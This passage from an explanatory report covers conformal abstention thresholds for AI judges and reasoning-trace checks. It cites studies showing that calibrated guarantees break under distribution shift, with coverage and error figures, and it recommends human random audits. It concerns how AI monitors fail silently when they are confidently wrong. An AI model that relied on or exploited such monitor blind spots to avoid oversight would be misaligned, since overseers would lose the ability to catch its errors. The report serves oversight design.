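The SCOPE guarantee no longer holds if the new work differs from the work used for calibration. *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (2026) tested a related method that decides how much of a model's written reasoning to accept before an error appears. A threshold calibrated on arithmetic problems with a 5% target gave an error rate of 14.8% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. A threshold calibrated on GSM8K gave 5.1% on the arithmetic problems, so a threshold can work on a different kind of problem, but a team can't assume it will.

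Kotte tested thresholds for tasks such as answering questions and extracting names from text. When the threshold came from one dataset and the new cases from another, the error rate exceeded the target in 14 of 16 tests. Adjusting the threshold as results came in didn't bring any of these 14 within the target, but it cut violations from 60% to 4% when the material changed gradually. Such adjustments require someone to keep checking accepted outputs, which uses some of the human time that abstention was supposed to save.

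Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *CS-WCP*, studied the problem directly for AI judges. Their method returns a set of possible answers to whether a verdict is correct, and effectively abstains when the set contains both "correct" and "incorrect". The set was meant to include the right answer at least 90% of the time. In 336 transfers from one kind of task to another, sets produced with standard calibration included the right answer 88.2% of the time on average and missed the 90% target in 128 transfers.

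A more cautious version, which allows for uncertainty about how the mix of cases has changed, raised the average to 96.2% and fell short in 48 transfers. But it returned both answers in at least 87% of cases, so people would have to decide nearly all of them. When Shihab and Afrin instead tuned a simpler method with 60 labelled cases from the new task, it fell short in only 11 transfers but returned both answers even more often.

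A team that uses an abstention threshold should also have people check a random sample of the accepted cases. If new material makes the auditor confidently wrong, it won't pass those errors to people.
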